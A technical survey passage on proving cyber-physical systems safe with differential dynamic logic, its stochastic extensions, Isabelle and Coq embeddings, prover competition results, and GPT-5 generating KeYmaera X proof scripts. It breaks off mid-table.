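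Feng and colleagues describe uncertainty less crudely than a finite list of candidates does, using bounds that tighten as measurements come in. In one of their examples, a train that receives the command u accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. With full braking, u = −B, the train's deceleration is at least θB − φ, calculated with the smallest possible θ and the largest possible φ. Suppose B is 5, θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.2. The guaranteed deceleration is then 3.8 m/s², and a train travelling at 20 metres per second needs 52.6 metres to stop. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ is at most 0.05, 42.6 metres are enough.

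A single proof, with the bounds as symbols, shows that the controller is safe, so the train needs no new proof while it is running. The proof must show that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The bounds come from noisy measurements and have a small probability of being wrong, so the guarantee is probabilistic. It also depends on assumptions about the noise, in this example that it follows a normal distribution with a known spread.

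### Proving a neural network safe in advance

A shield lets a neural network make bad suggestions and blocks them. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, prove before deployment that a particular network never makes such suggestions. For the car, they would have to show that in every state that satisfies the invariant J, the network's choice passes the controller monitor:

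```
J  →  controller monitor
```

This formula is about a single decision and contains no differential equations, so specialised tools for analysing neural networks can handle it. The dL proof about the envelope then extends the result to any number of decisions. Reachability tools for neural controllers normally stop after seconds of simulated motion. Teuber and colleagues tested some of these tools and found that approximation errors prevented guarantees over unlimited time.

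The formula contains squares and products such as v² and εv, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues split it into many linear problems and use exact arithmetic where the linear approximation is inconclusive. Their program handles networks built from *ReLU* units, which output the larger of their input and zero.

They applied it to cruise control, to steering and to neural networks that advise pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They proved the aircraft networks safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others, the networks' advice was unsafe, and the program listed all the regions where this happens. Engineers can use the list to retrain the network or build a fallback. A successful proof makes the controller monitor unnecessary, but the network's safety still depends on the accuracy of the physics model.

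### What monitors found in Autoware

Most of these experiments used simple simulators. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied Autoware, an open-source self-driving system that also runs on real vehicles. The paper covers the part that steers the car along a planned series of waypoints. That part's control algorithm was too complicated to verify directly, so the dL model allows any steering and acceleration that satisfy certain conditions.

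KeYmaera X proved that under these conditions the car stays within a narrow band around an arc to the waypoint and has the right speed when it arrives. Ishii adapted the model from earlier work but had to redo the proofs from scratch, because the old scripts used tactics that newer versions of KeYmaera X no longer support.

He then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, in two simulators, and cut the recordings into 2,000 to 2,800 stretches per simulator, each covering the approach to one waypoint. For a tolerance of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the results were:

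| What happened in the stretch | Simple simulator | AWSIM (more realistic) |
|---|---|---|
| The proof's starting conditions did not hold | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions held, and the car reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| A later condition failed, but the car reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A later condition failed, and the car missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| All conditions held, but the car missed the waypoint | 0% | 0% |

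The last row of the table is zero for every tolerance Ishii tried, as expected from the proof. But he removed stretches that did not cover the whole approach, so the table might omit cars that stopped short. About a sixth of the stretches in the simple simulator, and more than a fifth in AWSIM, fell outside the model. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, all conditions held and the car reached its waypoint in only 63.9 percent of stretches in the simple simulator and 43.7 percent in AWSIM.

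The theorem does not cover collisions, and some of the simulated drives failed for reasons Ishii could not determine. He checked the conditions only after the drives finished. The check is fast enough to run during a drive, but using it to override the controller would require a fallback, which he leaves to future work.

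## What changes when the model includes chance?

A dL theorem covers every behavior its model allows, however unlikely. This is too strict for some systems, because the worst case is extremely unlikely or because there is none. Platzer and others have therefore extended the logic with probabilities.

### When the worst case is useless

Platzer gives the example of a radio link that sometimes loses messages. A nondeterministic model allows each message to arrive or disappear, so they could all disappear, and nobody can prove that any will get through. But if the link loses one message in ten at random, the chance of losing ten in a row is one in ten billion.

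*An Adequate While-Language for Stochastic Hybrid Computation* (Neves, Proença and Souza, 2025) describes a cruise controller that acts after one second plus a random, exponentially distributed delay. Because the delay has no upper limit, no following distance is safe in every case. Likewise, if the control cycle of the car that must stop before a line has no upper limit ε, dL can prove the car safe only if it never accelerates.

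An engineer can sometimes keep the dL proof and handle chance separately. Suppose the length of the car's control cycle is random, with an exponential distribution and an average of 0.1 seconds. The probability that a cycle lasts longer than 2.07 seconds is then about one in a billion. If the proof assumes that no cycle lasts longer than ε = 2.07 seconds, the probability that this assumption fails at least once in 1,000 cycles is about one in a million. But with this ε, a car travelling at 20 metres per second may accelerate only if it is at least 104 metres from the line, instead of 54.35.

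Worst-case proofs suit uncertainty that a single number can bound. They suit wind less well, because it disturbs an aircraft continuously and gusts from different sides partly cancel. If 10,000 gusts each push the aircraft one centimetre left or right at random, it typically ends up about a metre off course, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 100 metres.

### Brownian motion

The usual model of continuous noise starts with a random walk. Every h seconds, a point moves up or down by √h, depending on a coin toss. The square of each step is h, and there are t/h steps in t seconds, so the average squared distance from the start is t, however small h is. *Brownian motion*, written W, is the limit of this walk as h shrinks to zero. Its change between times s and t follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t − s, and changes over separate periods are independent.

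The path of W has no jumps, but it has no rate of change either. In h seconds it moves by about √h, and √h divided by h grows without limit as h shrinks. An equation for noisy motion therefore describes small changes instead of rates:

```
dX  =  b(X) dt  +  σ(X) dW
```

In a *stochastic differential equation*, X changes over a short time h by about b(X)·h, called the drift, plus σ(X) times a random amount of size about √h. If σ is zero, the equation becomes an ordinary differential equation.

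In the equation dX = −X dt + X dW, X could be a machine's deviation from its target, with a controller that reduces the deviation and disturbances that grow with it. X starts at 0.5. In a hundredth of a second, the drift reduces X by 1 percent, and the noise adds or removes about 10 percent. If a coin toss decides the direction of the noise, each step multiplies X by 1.09 for heads or 0.89 for tails. Enough heads in a row will take X past any limit, so a worst-case proof that X stays below 1 is impossible, even though X never reaches 1 in most runs.

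### Formulas with random values

In 2011 Platzer introduced *stochastic differential dynamic logic* for such systems. Its programs, called *stochastic hybrid programs*, replace dL's open choices with random ones:

| dL | Stochastic version |
|---|---|
| `α ∪ β` runs either program | `λα ⊕ νβ` runs α with probability λ and β with probability ν = 1 − λ |
| `x := *` gives x any value | `x := *` draws x from a fixed distribution, for example evenly between 0 and 1 |
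| `x' = f(x) & Q` may stop at any moment while Q is true | `dx = b dt + σ dW & Q` stops exactly when the motion leaves Q |

Whether a run goes well now depends on chance, so a formula can't simply be true or false in a given starting state. Platzer works with numbers instead. If f is a function of the state, such as x², then ⟨α⟩f is the largest value that f takes at any moment during a run of α. (Strictly, it is the supremum, the smallest number that f never exceeds.) This value is random, because each run has its own maximum. A typical requirement limits the probability that it gets too large:

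```
P( ⟨α⟩f ≥ λ )  ≤  p
```

The diamond ⟨α⟩f is the largest value of f during a single run, not an average over runs. If f is 1 beyond the stop line and 0 before it, ⟨α⟩f is 1 for exactly the runs that cross the line at some moment, so its average over all runs is the probability of crossing. The box [α]f is defined as 1 − ⟨α⟩(1 − f), which is the smallest value of f during the run.

Many of the axioms are inequalities rather than equivalences. For instance, ⟨α⟩(f + g) is at most ⟨α⟩f + ⟨α⟩g, and it can be smaller because f and g may peak at different times. For a random choice, probabilities combine as a weighted average. If the brakes fail with probability 0.01, and the car crosses the line with probability 0.5 when they fail and 0.001 when they work, the overall probability of crossing is about 0.006.

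### Bounding the chance of ever crossing a threshold

dL proves that a quantity stays below a limit by looking at its rate of change. With noise there is no such rate for a single run, but there is one for the average over all runs from the same state. This average rate is the *infinitesimal generator*. For one variable and a smooth function f, it is:

```
Lf  =  b·f′  +  ½σ²·f″
```

The first term is the familiar Lie derivative, and the second is the effect of the noise. For x² in the example, the formula gives

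```
L(x²)  =  −x · 2x  +  ½x² · 2  =  −x²
```

The coin-toss version gives the same result. In a hundredth of a second, x² is multiplied by either 1.09² = 1.1881 or 0.89² = 0.7921, which average to 0.9901. So x² falls by about 1 percent on average, even though it rises by 19 percent in half of the cases. The random pushes up and down cancel on average in x but not in x², so the noise undoes half of the decrease that the drift alone would cause.

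A quantity whose average never rises is called a *supermartingale*. Suppose we follow X from 0.5 until x² first reaches 1, or until some time limit if it doesn't. Since x² starts at 0.25, its average at the end is at most 0.25. Let q be the fraction of runs that reached 1. These runs contribute q to the average, and the others cannot lower it because x² is never negative, so q is at most 0.25. This holds for every time limit, so the chance that x² *ever* reaches 1 is also at most 0.25.

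Platzer's proof rule packages this argument:

```
⟨α⟩(Q → f) ≤ λp        Q → f ≥ 0        Q → Lf ≤ 0
-----------------------------------------------------
P( ⟨α⟩⟨dx = b dt + σ dW & Q⟩ f ≥ λ )  ≤  p
```

The program α is whatever runs before the motion. In the example, α sets x to 0.5, with λ = 1 and p = 0.25. The rule also requires f to meet a technical condition, which always holds if Q is bounded. We can take x² < 9 as the domain, since a run has to pass 1 before it can leave that domain. If f is a polynomial, the second and third premises are real arithmetic, which quantifier elimination can decide. The person writing the proof has to supply f but does not need to use any probability theory.

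The bound depends on which function is chosen. In the example, the exact probability is 1/8, half the bound that x² gives. The function x³ gives the exact answer because its generator is −3x³ + 3x³ = 0, it starts at 1/8, and it is never negative on the domain 0 < x < 3. The function x⁴ does not work because its generator, 2x⁴, is positive, so its average rises.

Platzer's own example shows how loose a bound can be. A point starts with x² + y² ≤ 1/3, a jump halves x, and the point then follows

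```
dx = −(x/2) dt − y dW        dy = −(y/2) dt + x dW
```

With f = x² + y², the rule proves that the probability of f ever reaching 1 is at most 1/3. The actual probability is zero, because the distance from the centre never changes after the jump. The noise pushes the point along the tangent of a circle, which would slowly take it outwards like the Euler steps in an earlier section, but the drift pulls it back by exactly the same amount. Every power of x² + y² also has generator zero, so the rule can use higher powers as f to prove tighter bounds. The tenth power lowers the bound to 1/3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049, and higher powers bring it as close to zero as one likes.

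The failure probability is small only if f starts far below the threshold. To reach the 99.9995 percent probability of avoiding failure that US regulators require of train control, f would have to start at no more than 1/200,000 of the threshold.

The example is also favourable because its noise fades as X approaches zero. With noise of constant strength, as in dX = −X dt + dW, X eventually passes every threshold with probability 1, however strongly the controller pulls it back. A useful guarantee therefore needs a time limit T. We can add a clock t and use f = x² + (T − t), where T − t is a reserve that runs down over time, like the one in the car's condition K. The generator of f is −2x² + 1 − 1 = −2x², which is never positive. Starting from X = 0, the chance that x² reaches 25 within one second is therefore at most 1/25, or 4 percent. The true chance is far smaller. For a limit of 25 seconds,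 the same f gives a useless bound of 100 percent.

### A gap in the original definition

Probability theory assigns probabilities only to *measurable* events, which exclude some pathological sets of outcomes. Platzer therefore had to prove that the runs on which ⟨α⟩f exceeds a given value always form a measurable event. Roberts, Kopylov and Nogin (2021), in *Semantics and Axiomatization for Stochastic Differential Dynamic Logic*, found what appears to be an error in this proof.

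The maximum of f over a run involves uncountably many moments, and a maximum of uncountably many measurable functions need not be measurable. Platzer's argument therefore considers only rational times, which are countable, and approximates all others by them. This can miss a time when a condition holds. If x starts at 0 and grows at rate 1, the condition x² = 2 is true only at the irrational time √2. Roberts and colleagues do not show that any probability is undefined. This gap in the argument does not affect the examples above, because f changes continuously during the motion and the rational times give the same maximum.

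In this version of the logic, a motion can stop only at times from a countable list fixed in advance. A formula is valid if some list makes it true and adding more times never makes it false. For the condition x² = 2, any list that contains √2 works.

In dL, failed tests can lead to true theorems about useless models. To avoid this, the probabilistic extension also adds a third truth value, "indeterminate". If no branch of the controller applies, the program crashes and the safety claim becomes indeterminate instead of true. However, runs that leave the evolution domain still don't count, so a modeller can rule out accidents in the model by writing x ≤ m into the domain.

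They present the work as groundwork for a practical implementation, and their axioms use uniform substitution, the technique behind KeYmaera X's small kernel. For probabilities of noisy motion, they have only Platzer's threshold rule, and their soundness proof is essentially the same as his. They suggest adding rules based on other inequalities from probability theory, which could give sharper bounds.

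### Chance together with open choices

Platzer's stochastic programs have no nondeterministic choices. A theorem about a car would cover one controller that chooses between pedals with known probabilities, whereas a dL theorem covers every controller that respects the test S. Roberts and colleagues bring back the nondeterministic choice `α ∪ β`, so a program can contain both nondeterministic and random choices. This would also matter for the world models that Dalrymple and colleagues want, which have to handle both kinds of uncertainty.

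Chance and open choice are difficult to combine because the result depends on what is known when the choice is made. Suppose a program first sets a guess to heads or tails, as an open choice, and then tosses a fair coin. Anyone who guesses before the toss is right half the time. But Roberts and colleagues' definition uses the best option for each outcome of chance separately, including outcomes that come after the choice. Since one of the two guesses is always right, the formula "some choice leads to a correct guess" has probability 1.

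Assuming an opponent who knows all future gusts of wind is cautious for safety, because if the chance of an accident is small against that opponent, it is small against any real one. Giving a controller the same knowledge is too optimistic when the question is whether it can reach a goal, because a real controller cannot use information it doesn't have yet. A logic for such questions would need strategies, as in differential game logic, that depend only on what has happened so far.

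### Messages and simulated runs

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2015) start from a different notation in *Extending Hybrid CSP with Probability and Stochasticity*. Hybrid CSP describes processes that run in parallel and exchange messages, and these messages may interrupt a continuous motion. Their extension adds stochastic differential equations and makes random the choices that the model left open. If several messages are ready to interrupt a motion at the same moment, each one's weight determines its probability of going first.

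The proofs use a form of Hoare logic. A specification gives conditions on the start and end, what a process assumes about messages from its surroundings, and what it guarantees while it runs. Two processes can then be verified separately if each one's guarantees match the other's assumptions.

Their example is an aircraft that flies along a straight line while wind pushes it off course. Whenever it is off the line, it steers back at a 45-degree angle. A deviation beyond a given distance counts as dangerous. Because the wind has constant strength, the aircraft would eventually deviate too far on an endless flight, but the model ends when the flight segment does.

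Their rule for noisy motion has nearly the same premises as Platzer's, but its conclusion, as written, is weaker. Platzer's rule bounds the probability that f is above the threshold at some point during the motion, which is the bound safety requires. Their rule bounds only the probability that f is above the threshold at the end and the probability that it is above the threshold throughout. Neither bound covers an aircraft that strays dangerously far and then returns.

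The working tool for the language of Neves and colleagues is a simulator, an interpreter called Lince that runs a program many times and plots the results. The language combines ordinary differential equations with random draws, and stochastic differential equations are left for future work. They ran the cruise controller with random delays 50 times and counted how often the car reached the one ahead. Collisions were rare but did occur. Even 50 runs without a collision would only have shown, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of a collision in any one run is below about 6 percent.

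They also define mathematically the distribution of each program's outcomes at every moment, and prove that the interpreter's rules agree with this definition. This provides a basis for formal reasoning, but not yet a method for proving that collisions are rare.

### What is missing compared with dL

Platzer and Roberts et al. prove that the rules of these stochastic logics are sound. Neither gives a counterpart to dL's completeness theorems, so it is unclear which true probability bounds can be proved with these rules.

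Loops are a more practical limitation. The threshold rule covers a single stretch of noisy motion, but a controlled machine goes through one in every control cycle. Platzer's induction rule for loops requires that a quantity never rises on any run, and Roberts and colleagues' loop axiom also works run by run, so neither helps if the quantity falls only on average. One can still bound the risk of each cycle and add up the bounds. But if the bound per cycle is fixed, the total eventually reaches 1, whereas the car's safety theorem holds for any number of cycles.

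Barrier certificates can bound the same probabilities automatically. Prajna and colleagues extended them to stochastic systems in 2007, and Platzer took part of his inspiration from them. A stochastic barrier certificate is a function f that meets the premises of the threshold rule, with a low value at the start and a high value in the unsafe region, so both methods give the same bound for the same f. With barrier certificates, however, a program can search for f. For dX = −X dt + X dW, a search through the powers of x would settle on x³.

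As with Pegasus and KeYmaera X, a numerical search could propose f and a prover could check it. The logic would then connect the bound to the rest of the program, such as the jump that halves x in Platzer's example.

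## Can the same proofs be done in Isabelle, Rocq or PVS?

dL has needed extensions for each new kind of system, such as axioms for sine and exponential functions or a separate logic for noise. General-purpose proof assistants such as Isabelle, PVS and Rocq (formerly Coq) can express almost any mathematical statement, and their libraries already contain much of this mathematics, including many theorems about real numbers and derivatives. A user can define hybrid programs in one of these proof assistants and prove dL's axioms as theorems.

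*Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (Huerta y Munive, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents IsaVODEs, a framework of this kind, and gives several reasons for using Isabelle instead of a dedicated prover. Isabelle and Coq had exponential and trigonometric functions years before KeYmaera X did. Isabelle also supports more data types. The paper's model of an autonomous boat stores position, velocity and acceleration as vectors, the route as a list of waypoints and the obstacles as a set of points. In dL every variable holds a real number, so the three vectors become six variables, and a list of unknown length would need an encoding like the interleaved digits in the completeness proof.

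Isabelle users also verify ordinary software, so one kernel can check both the theorem about the boat's program and the theorem about the boat's motion, whereas KeYmaera X users have to transfer their result to another system.

### Deep and shallow embeddings

There are two ways to put a logic inside a proof assistant. Take a patient's blood glucose level g, which falls according to g' = −g. In slightly simplified notation, the equation looks like this:

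```
deep:      OSing g (Times (Const −1) (Var g))
shallow:   s  ↦  { X(t) : t ≥ 0, where X solves g' = −g and X(0) = s }
```

The first line is a *deep embedding*. It represents the equation as a tree of symbols, and a separate function assigns the tree a meaning. Because programs are data in this representation, one can write a function that lists the variables a program reads, or prove a statement about all programs by induction on their structure.

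The second line, a *shallow embedding*, is the meaning itself, a function from a start state s to the set of possible end states. Any function from Isabelle's library can replace −g without first being added to a grammar. But the user cannot inspect the symbols of such an expression from within the logic. IsaVODEs therefore tests whether changing a variable could change the expression's value. By this test, x − x does not depend on x, although x occurs in it. Uniform substitution, the rule that allows KeYmaera X's kernel to be small, requires inspecting the symbols, so it needs a deep embedding.

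### A machine-checked soundness proof for dL

In *Formally verified differential dynamic logic*, Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues (2017) used deep embeddings in Isabelle and Coq to check dL itself. They set out to prove that its axioms are valid and that uniform substitution and renaming preserve validity. Most axioms had simple proofs, but differential invariants required the mean value theorem. In Isabelle, the axioms for solutions and ghosts relied on the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which guarantees that a differential equation has exactly one solution from each initial state if its right-hand side is smooth enough.

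The work uncovered a bug in KeYmaera X. In dL, the symbol x' can also appear outside a differential equation, as a stored value. The following formula is valid because the assignment makes the two sides equal:

```
[x := x'] x = x'
```

KeYmaera X could rename x to y in this formula and obtain `[y := x'] y = y'`, which means that x' equals y' and is false in most states. The code checked for some conflicts before renaming but did not account for x'. The developers fixed the bug, and nothing in KeYmaera X had depended on it. Renaming was the only part of the kernel without a written soundness proof and the only part in which Bohrer and colleagues found an error.

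Each version also includes a dL proof checker that has been proved sound. Neither checker is ready to replace KeYmaera X's kernel. They have no built-in support for arithmetic, so the user has to prove each arithmetic fact separately in Isabelle or Coq. The ghost axiom covers only a single original equation, not a system.

A further gap in Coq is that the analysis library lacked the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, so Bohrer and colleagues could prove only that a property of the original system also holds after a ghost is added. The earlier proof that x > 0 persists under x' = −x uses the opposite direction, because it proves a fact about the extended system and transfers it back to the original.

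A verified kernel for everyday use would need to close these gaps, check arithmetic from witnesses and run as a standalone program. Until one exists, the soundness theorem covers the proof rules but not the code that implements them in KeYmaera X.

A checker inside Isabelle or Coq also depends on more trusted code than KeYmaera X does. Isabelle's core has 8,913 lines and Coq's has 16,538, compared with about 1,700 for KeYmaera X at the time. But a short program can still implement an unsound rule, and a formal soundness proof guards against that. The proof depends on a correct definition of what hybrid programs mean. Having two largely independent versions makes errors in that definition easier to catch, unless both share the same misconception.

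### A glucose controller in IsaVODEs

Work on shallow embeddings in Isabelle led to a library of verification components in 2019. The library used *Kleene algebra*, which treats choice between programs like addition and sequence like multiplication, and adds an operation for loops. It also used *predicate transformers*, functions such as [α] that turn a condition on the end state into a condition on the start state. A 2021 version simplified the notation and allowed richer kinds of state, and IsaVODEs extends that version.

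dL's axioms become equations about these functions, which the developers proved once and Isabelle's simplifier then applies automatically. Huerta y Munive and colleagues demonstrate this on a machine that regulates a patient's glucose:

```
ctrl  ≡  IF g ≤ g_m THEN g := g_M ELSE skip
dyn   ≡  {g' = −g}

LOOP (ctrl; dyn) INV (g ≥ 0)
```

When g has fallen to the warning level g_m or below, the machine immediately raises it to g_M. Otherwise it does nothing (`skip`). The constants satisfy 0 < g_m < g_M, and the claim is that g never becomes negative.

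The proof starts with the *flow*, a function that gives the state after t time units from any starting state. Here it is g·e^(−t). Isabelle accepts the flow only after a proof that it satisfies the differential equation and that no other solution exists. The user can get a candidate solution from Mathematica or SageMath, but Isabelle still has to certify it.

The loop rule then asks for the usual three facts. Two are trivial, because the invariant g ≥ 0 is also the starting condition and the claim. The third, that one round preserves the invariant, splits into two obligations:

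```
g ≥ 0 ∧ g ≤ g_m   →   ∀t≥0  g_M · e^(−t) ≥ 0
g ≥ 0 ∧ g > g_m   →   ∀t≥0  g · e^(−t) ≥ 0
```

Both follow from the library theorem that the exponential function is always positive. The dL proof for the same kind of equation used a ghost to avoid the exponential.

The theorem is a good illustration, but it rules out only negative glucose levels, and low positive levels are already dangerous for a patient. The model has no clock, so g can come arbitrarily close to zero before the machine acts again. If each cycle lasted at most ε and g started above g_m·e^(−ε), it would stay above that bound. For ε = 0.1, the bound is about 90 percent of the warning level g_m. The text also calls the injected substance insulin, although insulin lowers glucose, and a proof assistant would not detect this error.

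### Two aircraft

IsaVODEs can also prove invariants without a solution. In another of its examples, an aircraft has to avoid an intruder at the same altitude. Let x and y be the intruder's position as seen from the first aircraft and θ its direction. The speeds are v_o for the first aircraft and v_i for the intruder, and ω is the rate at which the first aircraft turns:

```
x' = v_i·cos θ − v_o + ω·y      y' = v_i·sin θ − ω·x      θ' = −ω
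```

The controller may fly straight ahead (ω = 0) under this condition:

```
I  ≡  v_i·sin θ·x − (v_i·cos θ − v_o)·y  >  v_o + v_i
```

While the aircraft flies straight, θ is constant and the rates of change of the two terms on the left of I cancel, so I stays true. I rules out a collision because its left side would be zero if x and y were both zero. A second condition, J, does the same while the aircraft turns at ω = 1. The proof that J rules out a collision uses library facts such as cos θ ≤ 1. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool finds such steps by calling external provers, then rebuilds the argument from Isabelle's own theorems.

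The invariants imply more than the theorem states. The left side of I is at most the distance between the aircraft times their relative speed, and that speed is at most v_o + v_i. The distance therefore stays above 1 during straight flight, and J gives the same bound for the turn.

But if the intruder approaches head-on, with y = 0 and θ = π, neither I nor J is true, so the model permits no further motion and the theorem does not cover what happens next. Models that exclude the dangerous runs are as easy to write in Isabelle as in KeYmaera X.

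### PVS, Rocq and hybrid CSP

NASA's Plaidypvs embeds dL in PVS and supports reasoning about classes of hybrid programs. An ordinary dL formula has a fixed number of variables, so convoys of five and six cars need separate theorems. In a general-purpose logic such as that of PVS, one can define the program for n cars and try to prove by induction that it is safe for every n.

VeriDrone, a Coq framework by Ricketts and colleagues, mixes deep and shallow embedding. According to Bohrer and colleagues, its logic uses discrete time steps and has a proved counterpart of differential invariants, but not of dL's other axioms for differential equations. Lean can also support such work, and the Taylor-model checker described earlier uses it to establish dL formulas of one particular kind.

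HHL Prover, built in Isabelle, handles models written in hybrid CSP, a notation for parallel processes that exchange messages. It represents each run as a list of blocks. A motion block contains the duration, the state at each moment and the messages the process is ready to exchange, while a communication block contains a message. In 2026 its developers verified a simplified scheduler that runs at most one task at a time and can interrupt it when a more urgent one is ready.

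HHLPy is a separate program for the part of hybrid CSP that excludes parallelism and messages. The user writes invariants and the names of proof rules next to the loops and equations, and HHLPy sends the resulting arithmetic to Z3 or the Wolfram Engine. For a water tank with a switching valve, it produced more than 690 obligations, and the solvers proved all of them. The proof shows that the water level stays between 190 and 1,100.

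### One door closer, three proofs

The theorem-proving category of ARCH-COMP allows a direct comparison. One of its problems models a door with a closing mechanism. The door's opening x follows x' = y, y' = ax + by, where the ax term pulls the door shut and the by term slows it down. If b² + 4a > 0, the damping is strong enough that a door released from rest never swings past the closed position, x = 0. For example, a = −2 and b = −3 satisfy this condition.

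Mitsch, Sheng and colleagues (2023) explain in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* that the equations become a single matrix equation in IsaVODEs. The proof shows that the matrix can be diagonalised and derives the solution. For these numbers, the solution is x₀(2e^(−t) − e^(−2t)), where x₀ is the initial opening, and it is never negative.

The KeYmaera X script works without solving the differential equations. It makes a differential cut with the condition −2x ≤ y ≤ 0, which immediately implies x ≥ 0. The inequality −2x ≤ y continues to hold because the rate of change of y + 2x is −(y + 2x), a multiple of y + 2x. The inequality y ≤ 0 continues to hold because when y = 0 and x ≥ 0, y' = −2x cannot be positive. Someone had to find the factor 2, which in general is (√(b² + 4a) − b)/2.

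HHLPy uses the same condition, but in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Mitsch, Patel and colleagues (2025) had to change the model. In hybrid CSP, a motion continues until it reaches the boundary of its domain, whereas in dL it may stop at any time. They therefore added a timer that starts at an arbitrary value and ends the motion when it runs out.

### What the competition results show

The largest comparison consists of 61 small problems. These are the latest results for each prover, with the KeYmaera X figures from the 2026 theorem-proving report:

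| Prover | Help from the user | Solved (of 61) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeYmaera X | complete proof script | 60 | 0.86 s |
| KeYmaera X | hints such as invariants | 49 | 0.59 s |
| KeYmaera X | none | 50 | 0.63 s |
| IsaVODEs (2023) | complete proof script | 59 | 0.59 or 2.39 s |
| HHLPy | invariants and names of proof rules | 50 | not given |
| HHL Prover | interactive proof | 49 | not given |

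The two times for IsaVODEs come from checking the problems together and one by one.

With scripts, KeYmaera X and IsaVODEs solve almost the same number of problems, but KeYmaera X relies more on unproved solver answers. In four of the 59 IsaVODEs proofs, only the Wolfram Engine checked some of the inequalities. The other 55 are proved entirely in Isabelle. KeYmaera X normally relies on its solver in this way in every proof. Both provers have trouble with progress. KeYmaera X's only unsolved problem is a progress proof, and one of the two that IsaVODEs missed is about whether a car with a clocked controller makes progress.

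Of 141 problems about nonlinear motion, KeYmaera X solved 101 with scripts and 85 without help, and HHLPy solved 103 with annotated invariants. The other two provers were not entered for these problems. KeYmaera X also solved all eight larger case studies with scripts, and five of them without help. In 2023, IsaVODEs was tried only on the train-control case study. It proved the safety part, needed the Wolfram Engine for a second part and left a third unproved.

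Small differences in these counts mean little, because technical details can change them by far more. Between 2025 and 2026, KeYmaera X's score on the nonlinear problems rose from 59 to 85 without help but fell from 96 to 56 with hints, because a new command-line interface no longer started the automatic search when the user's tactic failed. In 2023, using Z3 instead of the Wolfram Engine reduced the score on the small problems from 60 to 52.

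The developers also ran their provers on different computers, with time limits of 60 seconds per small problem for KeYmaera X and 300 seconds for HHLPy. The counts for HHLPy and HHL Prover have not changed since 2023. None of the reports measures how long people spent writing scripts or finding invariants, which probably takes the most effort.

The problems favour KeYmaera X, because they were written in dL and many come from its tutorials. Eight of HHLPy's eleven failures were problems that its developers could not translate. The same problem may also be stated differently in each prover. For a pendulum that must stay below the horizontal, IsaVODEs and HHLPy restrict the motion to angles between −π and π, while KeYmaera X does not. The restriction is harmless here, because the pendulum would have to pass the horizontal before reaching the top.

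Huerta y Munive and colleagues write that IsaVODEs performs at least as well as specialised provers on essential verification tasks. The competition results support this for checking proof scripts on small problems, but only KeYmaera X has reported results without human help. That automation is a strong reason to start with KeYmaera X for a polynomial model with a few variables. Isabelle is more attractive when the model contains matrices or lists, or when the proof must also cover the software.

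An engineer might eventually search for a proof in KeYmaera X and replay it in a checker like the one by Bohrer and colleagues. The main obstacle is that KeYmaera X accepts arithmetic from its solvers without proof.

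## Can language models find the proofs?

Most of what people have to supply to KeYmaera X takes insight to find but usually fits on a few lines: a loop invariant, a condition for a differential cut, a ghost equation, or a value that makes an existence claim true. Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and write text in response to a request. They can produce hundreds of plausible candidates. Many of these will be wrong, but KeYmaera X rejects every script that does not prove the theorem, so a wrong guess wastes only time and money.

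Language models may struggle to find these proofs because they do best at tasks they have seen often, and few KeYmaera X proofs are public. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *HybridProver* that the collections of formal proofs for Isabelle, Lean and Rocq contain over 200,000, 140,000 and 71,000 theorems, respectively. By comparison, the theorem-proving competition described earlier has 210 problems in total. Small errors can also make a tactic script fail. For example, if the number in `loop(J, 1)` points to the wrong formula, the script fails even if J is a suitable invariant.

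### Programs with open questions

A language model rarely finds a hard proof in one attempt, so developers embed it in a program that repeatedly prompts it and checks its answers. Laurent and Platzer (2025), in *A Modular Foundation for Building LLM-Enabled Software*, observe that such programs are hard to maintain because the description of the task gets mixed up with the code that searches for a solution. They propose *oracular programming*, which separates the two, and provide a Python framework for it called Delphyne.

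An oracular program has three parts. The *strategy* describes how to solve the problem but leaves some questions open. For the car's safety proof, it could look like this:

```
J       ←  ask for a loop invariant
script  ←  ask for a tactic script that uses J
ensure that KeYmaera X accepts the script
```

The strategy is nondeterministic, like a hybrid program, and `ensure` works like a test. The possible answers to the questions form a tree, and the task is to find a branch that ends in a proof.

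The *policy* determines how to search this tree and sets the budget. It might request ten invariants and try one script for each, or keep one invariant and try ten scripts. The programmer can change the policy without editing the strategy.

The third part is a set of *demonstrations*, examples of good and bad answers that the language model receives along with the question. Delphyne also runs them as tests. If someone changes the strategy and an old example no longer fits, the test fails and the programmer knows which example to repair.

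A strategy can replace one of its questions with a smaller strategy, such as one that tests each invariant on a few simulated journeys before passing it on. This makes it easier to try different ways of using a language model, though it doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

### Five problems for GPT-5

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, used Delphyne to connect GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. Their program works as follows:

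1. **Analysis.** GPT-5 reads the formula and describes which choices belong to Angel and which to Demon, and in what different ways the system can behave. The request includes a version of the skydiver as a worked example.
2. **Proposal.** GPT-5 writes a tactic script for the whole proof. It receives the formula, the analysis and a guide to KeYmaera X's tactic language.
3. **Check.** KeYmaera X runs the script. If the script completes the proof, the program stops.
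4. **Summary.** Otherwise, GPT-5 combines the last summary, the script and KeYmaera X's output into a new summary of what it has learned and what to try next. The program then returns to step 2.

Kabra and colleagues wrote the guide and the other instructions for dGL in general and did not adapt them to individual problems. They tried the program on five problems, all of which cover an unlimited number of rounds. For each problem they started four runs in parallel, and stopped them when one found a proof or when the four had together spent twelve dollars. They did this twice, which makes eight runs and at most 24 dollars per problem. The table gives the figures for the two sets of runs:

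| Problem | What the theorem states | Requests to GPT-5 | Cost in dollars | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
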